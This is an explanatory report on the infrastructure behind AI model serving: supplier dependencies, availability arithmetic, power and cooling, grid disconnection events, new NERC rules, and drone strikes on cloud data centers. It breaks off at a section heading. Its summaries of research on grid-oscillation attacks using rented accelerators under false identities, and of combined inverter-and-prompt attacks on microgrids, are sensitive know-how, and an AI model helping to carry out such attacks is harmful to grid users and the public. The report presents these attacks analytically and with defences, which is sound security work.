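# The security of AI model serving on commercial power, chips, clouds and networks

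## How an AI model is served and what it depends on

Model serving, or inference, means running a trained AI model to answer requests. When someone asks a question of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the answer comes from a data center, a building full of computers that may be thousands of kilometres away. The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training takes weeks or months to produce the weights, which are then used millions of times a day in serving.

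The computers that serve AI models depend on the same commercial infrastructure as the rest of the internet. They draw power from public grids, run on chips that few companies can make, and reach users over networks that other firms own. Most AI companies also rent their computers, many from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An attacker who wants to stop an AI service, spy on it or tamper with its answers therefore has many targets besides the model. The security of model serving concerns how those targets fail, what an attacker would gain by making them fail, and who should pay to protect them.

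### One request, there and back

When a user types a question into an AI app on a phone, the phone first has to look up the service's address. The app holds the service's name, but networks deliver traffic by numerical address, so the phone sends a query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The user's internet provider usually runs the server that takes the query, and the AI company usually hires a DNS firm or a cloud provider to run the servers that hold the definitive record. If the lookup fails, the user gets an error even if every machine that serves the model is working.

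Once the phone has an address, it connects to the nearest servers in a content delivery network. *Cloudbusting*, an Atlantic Council policy brief (Brackett, 2025), describes such networks as computers spread around the world to cut the distance, and so the delay, between a cloud and its users. The networks belong to specialist firms such as Cloudflare or to the hyperscalers. The servers usually decrypt the traffic, discard obvious junk and send back fixed material, such as page code, from their own storage. They can't store the model's answers in advance, since nearly every prompt (the text a user sends to a model) is new. So they pass the prompt on over long-distance fibre, which belongs to telecom carriers or hyperscalers. Brackett points out that these servers are well placed to spot attacks. An intruder who got into them could also read users' traffic.

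Next, the service logs the user in by checking a password or a digital token against its account records, and looks up what the user has paid for. The AI company sets the rules, but the account database typically runs on a cloud provider's machines. Some users sign in through their Google, Apple or Microsoft account, which makes login depend on another company's identity system as well.

A load balancer, often supplied by the cloud provider, then spreads the requests over sites and machines and skips those that have stopped responding. On top of this, Anthropic has added its own "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns work to different chips in different clouds and took years to build. This description comes from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, as quoted in *Anthropic plans to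 spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

The scheduler is the last step before the chips. It queues requests and groups them into batches, because an accelerator (a chip, usually a GPU, built for the arithmetic that AI models need) is far more efficient when it processes many requests at once. The AI company may write this software itself and still run it on a rented cluster manager. According to Brackett, Anthropic uses Amazon's managed service for its largest training and inference jobs, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, monitors and orchestrates inference for OpenAI's models.

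A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips each hold part of it and have to work in step. According to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, Amazon links 64 of its Trainium2 chips into a single machine with about 6 terabytes of shared memory, so that many inference jobs can stay inside one machine. The chips first process the prompt, then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They keep intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. The service sends the tokens back as they are produced, along roughly the same route the prompt took and often through a filter for forbidden content. It also writes the conversation to a database.

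The company that offers a chatbot may own very little of the buildings, cooling and power supply that its chips depend on. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to the Global Data Center Hub newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power, so other firms are responsible for much of their physical protection.

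### How serving differs from training

Anthropic uses one pool of computing capacity for all purposes. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Serving and training pose quite different security problems, even when they share machines.

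Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators in one synchronized calculation. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as having bursty power demand and low portability, and inference as having sustained demand and medium portability. When a training run loses power, engineers restart it from the last saved checkpoint. The company loses some hours of work, but people outside it may not notice. Serving runs day and night and always has active users, so even a one-minute interruption affects them immediately.

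Serving also needs low delay, and Cruzes concludes that inference has to stay close to its users. How close depends on the use. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a data center 5,000 kilometres away adds about 50 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone who waits several seconds for a written answer won't notice, but the delay matters more in a voice conversation. It also matters more for an AI agent that makes 200 calls to the model one after another, because the delays add up to ten seconds. For plain text chat, distance seems to be a weaker limit on moving the work than Cruzes suggests, and finding available accelerators elsewhere may be harder. Anthropic states in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reports, that demand has consistently exceeded its compute.

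Serving a model leaves its weights unchanged, so the work can move between sites. An operator can copy the file to ten sites, and any of them can answer any request. Each copy protects against the loss of a site, but it is also another copy that a thief could take or a saboteur could alter. If a second site has a different make of chip, the operator must adapt the software that runs the model before using that site. Such adaptation was part of Anthropic's years of work on orchestration.

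Apart from the weights, a serving machine keeps little state, meaning information that has to survive from one moment to the next. If a server fails mid-answer, another can rebuild the cache from the text of the conversation, and the user loses a few seconds. Stored conversations and account records cannot be recomputed, so they need backups, and they are among the first things a spy would want to read. Caches should get some of the same protection while they exist, because they derive from users' private text.

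### Regions, zones and control planes

Cloud providers group their data centers into geographical regions and divide each region into several availability zones, each with one or more data centers. They design the zones to fail independently, usually by giving each one separate power and network connections. A service spread over three zones, with enough capacity in each, should survive a fire in one of them. But the zones in a region are fairly close together so that they can exchange data quickly, which means the same storm, grid failure or war can affect several at once. Strikes on data centers in 2026 showed the risk from war.

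The control plane is the software a cloud uses to start, stop, connect and authorize its machines. It is distinct from the data plane, which carries the customers' work. If the control plane fails, a chatbot that is already running may keep answering for hours, but its operator may be unable to add machines, replace broken ones or move the service elsewhere. Those are the things an operator most needs to do when something else has gone wrong. An intruder with enough authority over the control plane can shut down machines across several zones without physical access to any of the buildings.

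### Who runs on what in late 2026

Anthropic's prospectus describes its suppliers in unusual detail. According to the prospectus, Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, although the first capacity under the AMD contract isn't due until 2027. When Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom in April, it argued that using a range of chips gives customers greater resilience.

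That is probably true, but the orders are spread less evenly than the list of names suggests. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the prospectus to roughly $782–807 billion. The three deals for TPUs total $401–426 billion, so a serious flaw in the TPU would affect about half of Anthropic's orders by value.

Anthropic also can't easily leave its cloud contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware read the first version of the prospectus to mean that Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it, with an exception for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. If a break-in at one of the three destroyed Anthropic's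 trust in it, Anthropic might still have to pay for machines it no longer wanted to use.

OpenAI's listing papers are still confidential, so this account of its suppliers draws more on announcements and press reports. OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*, and in October 2025 it announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design with Broadcom. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*, OpenAI intends to deploy the first of these accelerators before the end of 2026 and has rented Google's TPUs since 2025. The news site The Information has reported that OpenAI will now also buy TPUs, on undisclosed terms. A six-year deal for 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave followed in November, as Dina (2026) describes in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

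Google is unusual in that it designs the TPU, owns the cloud and trains the Gemini models, so a request to Gemini can stay on Google's own property for much of its path. Google also supplies TPUs to its competitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Google's chip business, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle among the customers.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, can run on any suitable machine, so no single map shows what they all depend on. Their hosts may still rent from the same cloud companies as the hosts of other models. Brackett, writing in late 2025, lists Stability AI, which has published open-weight image models, among the users of Google's TPU platform.

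Claude and ChatGPT compete for the same customers, and a cautious business might well keep one as a reserve for the other. The two have at least these suppliers in common:

| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (cloud) | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 (Tom's Hardware) | Azure runs inference for its models (Brackett) |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $121.3 billion (Sean) | Rents them since 2025; reported plan to buy (TechRadar) |
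| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment (Tom's Hardware) | Partner for its own accelerator (Outlook Business) |
| Nvidia (GPUs) | Through Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda (Tom's Hardware) | Relies on them heavily (Outlook Business) |
| AMD (GPUs) | Expected to exceed $20 billion, from 2027 (Tom's Hardware) | 457 megawatts through TensorWave (Dina) |
| CoreWeave (cloud) | Multi-year agreement of April 2026 (Converge Digest) | Through a contract with Google (Brackett) |

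A customer would be least likely to discover the arrangement in the last row. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI work. Google arranged to supply OpenAI with computing power from CoreWeave's machines, and Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A bank that buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft and keeps Claude in reserve can't tell from its two contracts whether both services run in the same building. Brackett adds that neoclouds don't yet have a long record of security and reliability, and that customers short of computing power may take whatever they can get and consider security later.

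Buying the same model through two providers does not protect a customer from a problem in the model itself. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer with accounts at two of them gets separate logins and load balancers, and possibly different kinds of chip. But if both accounts call the same version of Claude, an error or a hidden alteration in its original weights would reach the customer by both routes.

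Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading accelerators of both Nvidia and AMD, so changing chip brands does little to reduce dependence on it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic names its dependence on chip production in Taiwan, and on TSMC in particular, as a significant vulnerability. A halt at TSMC's factories would delay new machines and spare parts, but accelerators already in data centers would keep working.

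### What can be lost, and how dependencies add up

Security engineers classify damage by what the owner loses. Loss of availability means the service doesn't answer, or answers too slowly to be useful. Loss of integrity means someone has changed the weights, the software or the answers without permission. Loss of confidentiality means someone has read private data without permission, such as users' conversations or the weights. An outage is obvious and ends when the service is repaired. An alteration can go unnoticed for months while the service appears healthy, and a thief who has copied data still has it after the system is repaired.

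Of the three, availability lends itself best to arithmetic. Suppose that a service needs n layers, that it stops if any one of them stops, and that the layers fail independently of each other. Engineers call such layers dependencies in series. If the first layer works for a fraction A₁ of the time, the second for A₂ and so on, then the whole service works for the fraction

A = A₁ × A₂ × ... × Aₙ

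Six of the layers in the path above are name lookup, the content delivery network, login, the load balancer and scheduler, the accelerators, and the power supply. If each works 99.9% of the time, each is down for just under 9 hours a year. A service that needs all six works about 99.4% of the time (0.999^6), so its users lose about 52 hours a year even though every supplier can truthfully report 99.9%.

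To bring the whole service back up to 99.9%, each of the six layers would need about 99.98% availability, or an hour and a half of outage a year. A single unreliable layer can cause most of the outage. If login alone drops to 99% while the other five layers stay at 99.9%, the total falls to 98.5%, or about 131 hours of outage a year. Spending money on better accelerators would barely reduce that figure.

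The layers don't fail independently, since a power cut can take out login and accelerators together. When a service needs every layer to work, this overlap reduces total downtime, if anything. Six layers would cause 52.6 hours of downtime a year if their outages never overlapped, but only 8.8 hours if they always failed at the same moment. Shared causes do harm when the same event also disables a backup that the operator is counting on.

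A more serious limit is that these percentages usually come from past accidents, averaged over a year. An attacker can choose which layer to take down and when, and may keep it down for as long as the attack can continue, so a supplier's record of 99.9% is weak evidence of how it would hold up under attack. The formula also leaves out the other two kinds of loss. For example, a login system that an intruder is secretly reading still counts as fully available.

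## Power and cooling

Every layer of model serving needs electricity. It reaches an accelerator through a long chain of equipment, and a cooling system must remove nearly all of that energy as heat. When any of this equipment fails, the service runs only as long as the next backup lasts.

### From the grid to the rack

The transmission grid carries electricity long distances at high voltage, which reduces losses in the lines. A large data center usually connects to this grid through a substation on or near its site. Large transformers in the substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones close to the computer halls lower it again. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply and isolates faults. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where power supply units convert it to the low-voltage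 direct current that chips use.

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provides power during the first moments of an outage. *Incident Review*, a January 2025 report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US grid, describes three UPS designs. Some data centers have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts with their own battery banks. Others put a battery unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third design stores energy in a heavy spinning flywheel, which drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

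All three only have to last until the diesel generators are running. Batteries typically carry the full load for five to ten minutes, though some racks of accelerators have less than two minutes of battery power. A flywheel lasts for ten to twenty seconds. Diesel generators usually start within a minute, and many data centers keep enough fuel for one to three days. After that, the operator depends on tanker trucks, and hospitals, waterworks and other data centers in the same blackout will want them too.

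A site that draws 300 megawatts needs about 100 three-megawatt generators to carry its whole load. That is expensive, and not every operator pays for it. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the GPUs at its new AI site in Atlanta would run without generators or UPS because the local grid was reliable enough. Relying on the grid may well be sensible as a protection against accidents, but the grid's record comes from years in which nobody was trying to cut off that site, so it is weak evidence of how the site would fare against a saboteur.

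### How quickly accelerators overheat

A rack of current accelerators can draw 120 kilowatts, about as much as eighty domestic heaters. Air can't carry that much heat out of a rack, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a separate water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the liquid warms up at a rate that depends on how much of it there is. The time until it gets too hot is roughly

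t = m × c × ΔT / P

where m is the mass of the liquid, c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, ΔT the rise that the chips can tolerate, and P the power that the rack draws. Suppose the rack draws 120 kilowatts, its cooling loop holds 50 kilograms of water, and the water can warm by 20°C. Water needs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram and degree, so the operator has 50 × 4.2 × 20 / 120 = 35 seconds. If the pumps stop too, each chip has only the liquid in its own plate, and it overheats within seconds.

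Operators gain time by connecting the pumps to the UPS and keeping tanks of cold water. A tank of 10,000 litres for each megawatt of load takes about seven minutes to warm by 10°C, which is enough time for generators to start and chillers to restart. Accelerators also slow down as they get hot and then switch off, so a cooling failure is much more likely to interrupt a service than to destroy its chips.

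Spare cooling units don't help if the same event stops all of them. During the London heatwave of July 19, 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a Google data center, and Google shut down part of an availability zone to protect the machines. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage disturbances, according to NERC, so a dip that the servers keep running through on battery power may still stop their cooling.

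### Attacks on substations and cables

The large transformers in a substation are among the hardest parts of the chain to replace. Manufacturers build each one to order for a particular voltage and place in the network, using a special grade of steel that few mills make. A transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, so moving it may take a special rail car and months of planning. In recent years utilities have typically waited two to four years for a new one. A utility with a compatible spare can recover much sooner, but it can't keep a spare for every design.

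In the early hours of April 16, 2013, one or more gunmen fired more than 100 rifle rounds at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. They hit 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage. The utility PG&E routed power around the substation and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took almost four weeks. On December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them until December 7.

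In the Berlin attack of January 3, 2026, arsonists targeted cables instead of transformers, burning high-voltage lines on a canal bridge in the southwest of the city. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, and the grid operator reconnected the last of them on January 7. Outages like these are counted in customers, not megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per customer, a guess for a cold evening, each of the two blackouts would have cut off somewhat less than 100 megawatts.

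A single large AI data center can draw several times as much power. Metcalf therefore offers limited reassurance, because PG&E had other lines with room to carry the power, while a data center of several hundred megawatts may depend on one substation that nothing nearby can replace. War has also damaged substations at sites of the Russian company Yandex. A four-day outage would outlast the fuel stored at many sites, so the data center would need deliveries during a local emergency. None of these three attacks is known to have stopped an AI service, so none tested this.

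### When data centers leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centers. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, as they should when a fault might be temporary. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. According to NERC's review, each short circuit lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, during which the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly and disconnected no customers.

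All of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of lost load came from data centers, which disconnected themselves from the grid and switched to backup power. Many sites had controls that count voltage dips and, after a certain number in a short time, transfer the whole site to backup until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

Backup power kept the servers running, but the grid suddenly had more generation than it needed. Generation must match demand from moment to moment; if demand drops, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level. Operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability, but grid planners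 had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of this much demand.

According to POWER Magazine, a sudden drop in load is harder to absorb when generators are already running near their minimum output, because they can't reduce it much further. The grid is also at risk if many sites reconnect at the same moment, because it has to supply that power at once. NERC therefore recommends that utilities agree with large customers on how quickly their load may return.

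Since the July 2024 event, PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, has reported another transfer of about 1,500 megawatts, on February 17, 2025, and a far larger one, on July 22, 2026. On the morning of the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage and led a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. In a preliminary investigation, PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two groups. Load across its region fell by almost 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

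PJM's operators brought generation and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes, against a standard of thirty, and saw no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is still more worrying than anything in 2024, because data centers with different owners had protection that reacted to the same signal, and when some reacted, they set off the rest. This was a common-cause failure of the systems meant to keep each site independent of problems on the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the fault was normal and that data centers "are disconnecting too early".

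In its 2025 forecast, PJM projects that its peak load will rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

### What NERC wants from large computing loads

NERC's mandatory standards have long applied to power stations and grid companies but not to data centers, which counted as ordinary customers. NERC now wants to regulate the largest data centers directly. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes a March 2026 filing in which NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, pointed to events in Virginia and Texas where data centers had "responded to, and amplified, grid instability".

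On May 4 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which tells power companies how to model, test, monitor and protect the grid around computing loads. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by August 3, but its seven actions are not mandatory and NERC can't penalize companies that ignore them, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

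Binding rules depend on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC. On July 16, six days before the largest transfer, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards and rules for registering the companies behind computing loads, both by December 31, 2026. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027. The three main drafts NERC (2026) released for comment in August cover how a site connects and what data it supplies for grid models, how it communicates with grid operators, and how its protection systems coordinate with theirs. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, and they passed NERC's final ballot in October, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

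*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on December 2 that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals to FERC in November. The new NERC standards therefore still needed FERC's approval at the start of December 2026. They also leave out the rule that would have mattered most in Virginia, a minimum requirement for ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to set such requirements only in 2027, but The Vanguard USA reports that PJM filed its own ride-through provisions in November, citing the July event.

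A ride-through rule places a real burden on data centers. Their owners set protection equipment to disconnect from the grid early because an unnecessary hour on diesel costs them little, while a damaged server hall costs them a great deal. The harm from disconnecting early falls mostly on the grid and its other users.

### Swings in the power that computers draw

A data center can also disturb the grid while connected if its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. NERC has reported "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for a human operator to respond to. Engineers have traced one sustained oscillation in the network of Dominion Energy, the Virginia utility, to a data center, and no attacker was involved.

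Training makes power use rise and fall at each step, because thousands of accelerators compute together and then wait together while they exchange results. Power use during serving is more irregular. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) combines measurements of GPU servers with a model of how their loads add up. A GPU draws 80–90% of its rated power while it processes a prompt, 40–60% while it produces the answer token by token, and less when it is idle. Many of these changes cancel out across a large site because users send their prompts at unrelated times. Fewer cancel out when more bursts coincide, so the paper simulates each server individually instead of assuming a constant load.

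If the power draw of N equal jobs rises and falls at unrelated times, their combined swing is typically about 1/√N of what it would be if they moved in step. The swing is about 10% of that maximum for a hundred jobs and 50% for four. Anyone who could synchronize the hundred jobs would make the swing about ten times larger without using more energy.

*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether a customer could do this on purpose. The attacker rents whole accelerators in one region, using false identities to get around providers' per-customer limits, and causes harm by running many deliberately inefficient training jobs in sync. Each job looks like the work of a careless but genuine customer. The attacker needs no access to the data center's controls or to the power company.

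Alexakis and colleagues measured how closely a GPU's power use follows a commanded rhythm, and took the result as the limit on how precisely an attacker could shape it. They also ran a test, with permission, on one of the world's twenty largest supercomputers, using a few CPU nodes because the GPU section wasn't ready. The voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, rose and fell in time with the computation, though by only 0.2 volts.

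Alexakis and colleagues modeled a rented data center, and their results suggest that large power swings may not require an attacker. When one job uses all the AI capacity, the site's peak-to-trough power swing is 58% of its average power. When many unrelated jobs share the capacity, the swing is only 12%. In the case they consider most realistic, three large jobs account for 40% of the demand, and the swing is 29% without any coordination.

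Whether the grid can absorb such a swing depends partly on its generators' control systems. These normally damp oscillations, but their output is limited. In simulations on a standard test network, a large swing drove them to their limits, and they could no longer counteract it properly. At the worst point, one generator's response was about nine times what a simpler calculation that ignored those limits had predicted. The oscillation lasted as long as the computing load drove it, but it did not grow without bound. Alexakis and colleagues say that such an oscillation may lead generators to reduce their output or disconnect, but they did not simulate a blackout.

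### From twenty nodes to a gigawatt

The paper's main experiment connects real computers to a simulated grid. The 20 computers have ordinary processors and together draw at most about 9 kilowatts. Alexakis and colleagues made them imitate the power pattern of AI training. An amplifier supplied them with the voltage that the simulation calculated, and the simulation received their measured power use in return. Alexakis and colleagues used public information to build the grid model, which represents Saudi Arabia's transmission network with 799 buses (the points where lines, power stations and customers meet) and 73 generators.

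The simulation multiplied the measured power by more than 100,000 to represent a data center that draws one gigawatt on average, and it assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls every node. Once the attacker synchronized the jobs, the site's demand swung between about 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts, and the frequency of a generator in the same region oscillated by an average of 0.067 hertz. The loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz at its peak, though on a much larger grid. The simulated disturbance was also continuous, which strains generators differently than a single jump does.

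The weakest part of the experiment is scaling up the power of twenty nodes, because this assumes that a much larger number would be as well synchronized as twenty in one laboratory, which are easy to start together. An attacker who wanted a whole gigawatt would have to rent hundreds of thousands of accelerators without raising suspicion, in a market where Anthropic can't get as many as it wants. A smaller share of a site might be enough, since the generator controls on the test network reached their limits at power swings far below what one large data center can produce. Whether that holds on a real grid depends on settings that power companies don't publish, batteries inside the data center that smooth the load, protective devices, and operators who might disconnect the site. The simulation can show that the mechanism is physically possible, but not how likely an attack is to work. Nobody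 has reported such an attack.

Alexakis and colleagues propose a defence in two parts. The first finds out which jobs are causing a swing. For each job i it calculates

ΔEᵢ = E(all jobs) − E(all jobs except i)

where E adds up, over a period of observation, the square of the difference between the site's power and its average. If a job rises when the others rise, removing it makes the total much smoother, so its ΔEᵢ is large. If it rises when the others fall, ΔEᵢ may be negative, and the job is helping. In a simulated site with 5,040 nodes, all 3,455 nodes that belonged to the three large jobs ranked above every other node. The calculation can't tell a saboteur from a wasteful customer, and Alexakis and colleagues leave that judgement to the operator. They suggest that customers should have to declare training jobs in advance.

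The second part reschedules the jobs. The operator slows them slightly so that their power use rises and falls at the same rate, then delays each one so that its peaks coincide with the others' lows. In the gigawatt experiment, this reduced the average swing in the site's power from 199 to 31 megawatts and the generator's oscillation by 70%. The method works less well with irregular jobs, and removed only 40% to 50% of the oscillation energy when their timing varied by 10%. In a second simulation, with two data centers in different cities, the operator had to slow one of them by 6%.

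This method seems well suited to training, where finishing a job slightly later does little harm. But the operator needs power readings for each job and the right to delay a customer's work. The method is less useful for serving, because answering users doesn't follow a regular pattern that the operator could shift. A serving company would benefit mostly from steadier power on a grid it shares with someone else's training jobs.

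### Attacks on a data center's own power supply

Some data centers reduce their dependence on the public grid by building a microgrid, a local network with its own generation and storage. This gives attackers another point of entry. Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which software-controlled devices called inverters convert to alternating current. If the software is reachable over a network, an attacker may be able to change its settings remotely.

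*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, August 2026) simulates an attack through both a data center's microgrid and its AI service. The attacker has broken into the interface for updating inverter settings and can read the microgrid's measurements. The attacker is also an ordinary user of the AI service and sends prompts that consume excess computing, which raises the data center's power use. Each change is small enough to avoid triggering protection immediately.

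Yu and colleagues judge whether the microgrid stays stable by calculating how a small disturbance develops. Its size changes roughly as e^(σt), where t is time in seconds, so it dies away if σ is negative and grows if σ is positive. At one moment they examined closely, the worst σ was −0.341 with tampered inverters alone and −1.317 with altered computing demand alone, so the system remained stable in both cases. With both together, the worst σ was +0.734, at which a disturbance doubles in about a second.

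The attacker also needs good timing. Yu and colleagues examined 7,200 points at one-minute intervals over five days, and varied the sunshine and the response of the computing load to allow for uncertainty. At 66% of the points, at least one of the variations was unstable. But the combined attack reached their threshold of 90% confidence at only 41 points (0.6%), in eight short periods. During an attack in one of these periods, the simulated frequency swung between 37.80 and 61.35 hertz on a 50-hertz system, while during an attack at another time it stayed between 49.79 and 50.65 hertz.

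Yu and colleagues did not test the attacks on hardware, and the small scale is a serious weakness. The attacks they list use a load of 20 to 25 kilowatts, about a fifth of what one rack of current accelerators can draw. They based the load's electrical behaviour on measurements from a university data center, which may behave quite differently from a building full of GPUs. A real inverter would normally disconnect long before the frequency fell to 38 hertz, so the site would probably switch to backup power rather than keep oscillating.

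The results are more useful for deciding what to protect first. Within the limits that Yu and colleagues set, extra computing demand alone did not make the microgrid unstable at any of the 7,200 points in the simulation. Keeping intruders out of the inverter settings would have stopped all of the combined attacks, even if the operator could not recognize the malicious prompts.

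## Data centers struck in war

Drones disabled commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones damaged three sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. In September, Russia stepped up its strikes on data centers in Ukraine. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three sites of Yandex, the Russian company that runs the country's main search engine, a large cloud and the AI assistant Alice. Most of what is known about the effects on AI comes from Russia, because Yandex announced which of its models were working again and when.

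### The Gulf

The United States and Israel bombed several Iranian cities on February 28, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Drones reached AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain early on March 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). At first Amazon reported only that unidentified objects had struck one UAE site and started a fire. Goel's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (2026) reported that by March 3 Amazon had confirmed direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and damage to a facility in Bahrain from a nearby strike.

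The blasts damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. In some places, the water used to put out fires did more damage. Tom's Hardware reports that the fire risk led to a power cut, and that Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power safely. Batteries and diesel generators are little help in that situation, because a wet or burnt building may be unsafe to power from any source.

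The strikes badly impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. The third kept running, though some of its services had problems. Engineers first tried to restore S3, Amazon's main storage service, and DynamoDB, a database service, because many other services depend on them. Some of this work was in software and could go ahead before the buildings were repaired, but the rest had to wait. Amazon warned early on that recovery would be slow.

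Goel lists rented virtual servers, storage, databases and monitoring among the affected services, but no AI product. The list is incomplete, so it doesn't show whether any AI service failed in the Gulf, or for how long. A company serving a model from the damaged zones would probably have rented those virtual servers and kept its weights in that storage, and it would have lost both. The damage disrupted some banking operations, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

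After the first strikes, Amazon urged customers in both countries to move their work to other regions. Most of those in Bahrain did so before April, when a second zone failed there and took the whole region offline. The Times of Israel describes the April failure as a disruption, not a second strike, so its cause is uncertain. Before that failure, customers in Bahrain had several weeks to copy their data out while part of the region still worked. Those who had no copy elsewhere when the second zone failed lost data.

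On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover some of the data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes the two notices. In Bahrain, Amazon could not restore anything that customers had stored only in that region. In the UAE, it could not restore what they had stored only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

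Amazon has confirmed that drones caused the damage, but this doesn't show that Iran was aiming at Amazon. Tom's Hardware wrote in March that it could not be certain the hits were deliberate. Reports also described a hit on a Dubai site of Oracle, another American cloud company, and Iran claimed a further strike in July. Because governments at war may exaggerate the damage they cause and companies may play down their losses, the Oracle hit and the July strike don't belong in a count of known damage unless the owners confirm them.

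In October, Iran's security chief explicitly warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The UAE is reconsidering its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. Reuters reported in September that the options included spreading the facilities out, putting some underground and making buildings blast-resistant.

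In its September notices, Amazon gave no date for full repairs. It was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and promised an update in the coming months. For Bahrain, it promised only a further update in early 2027.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

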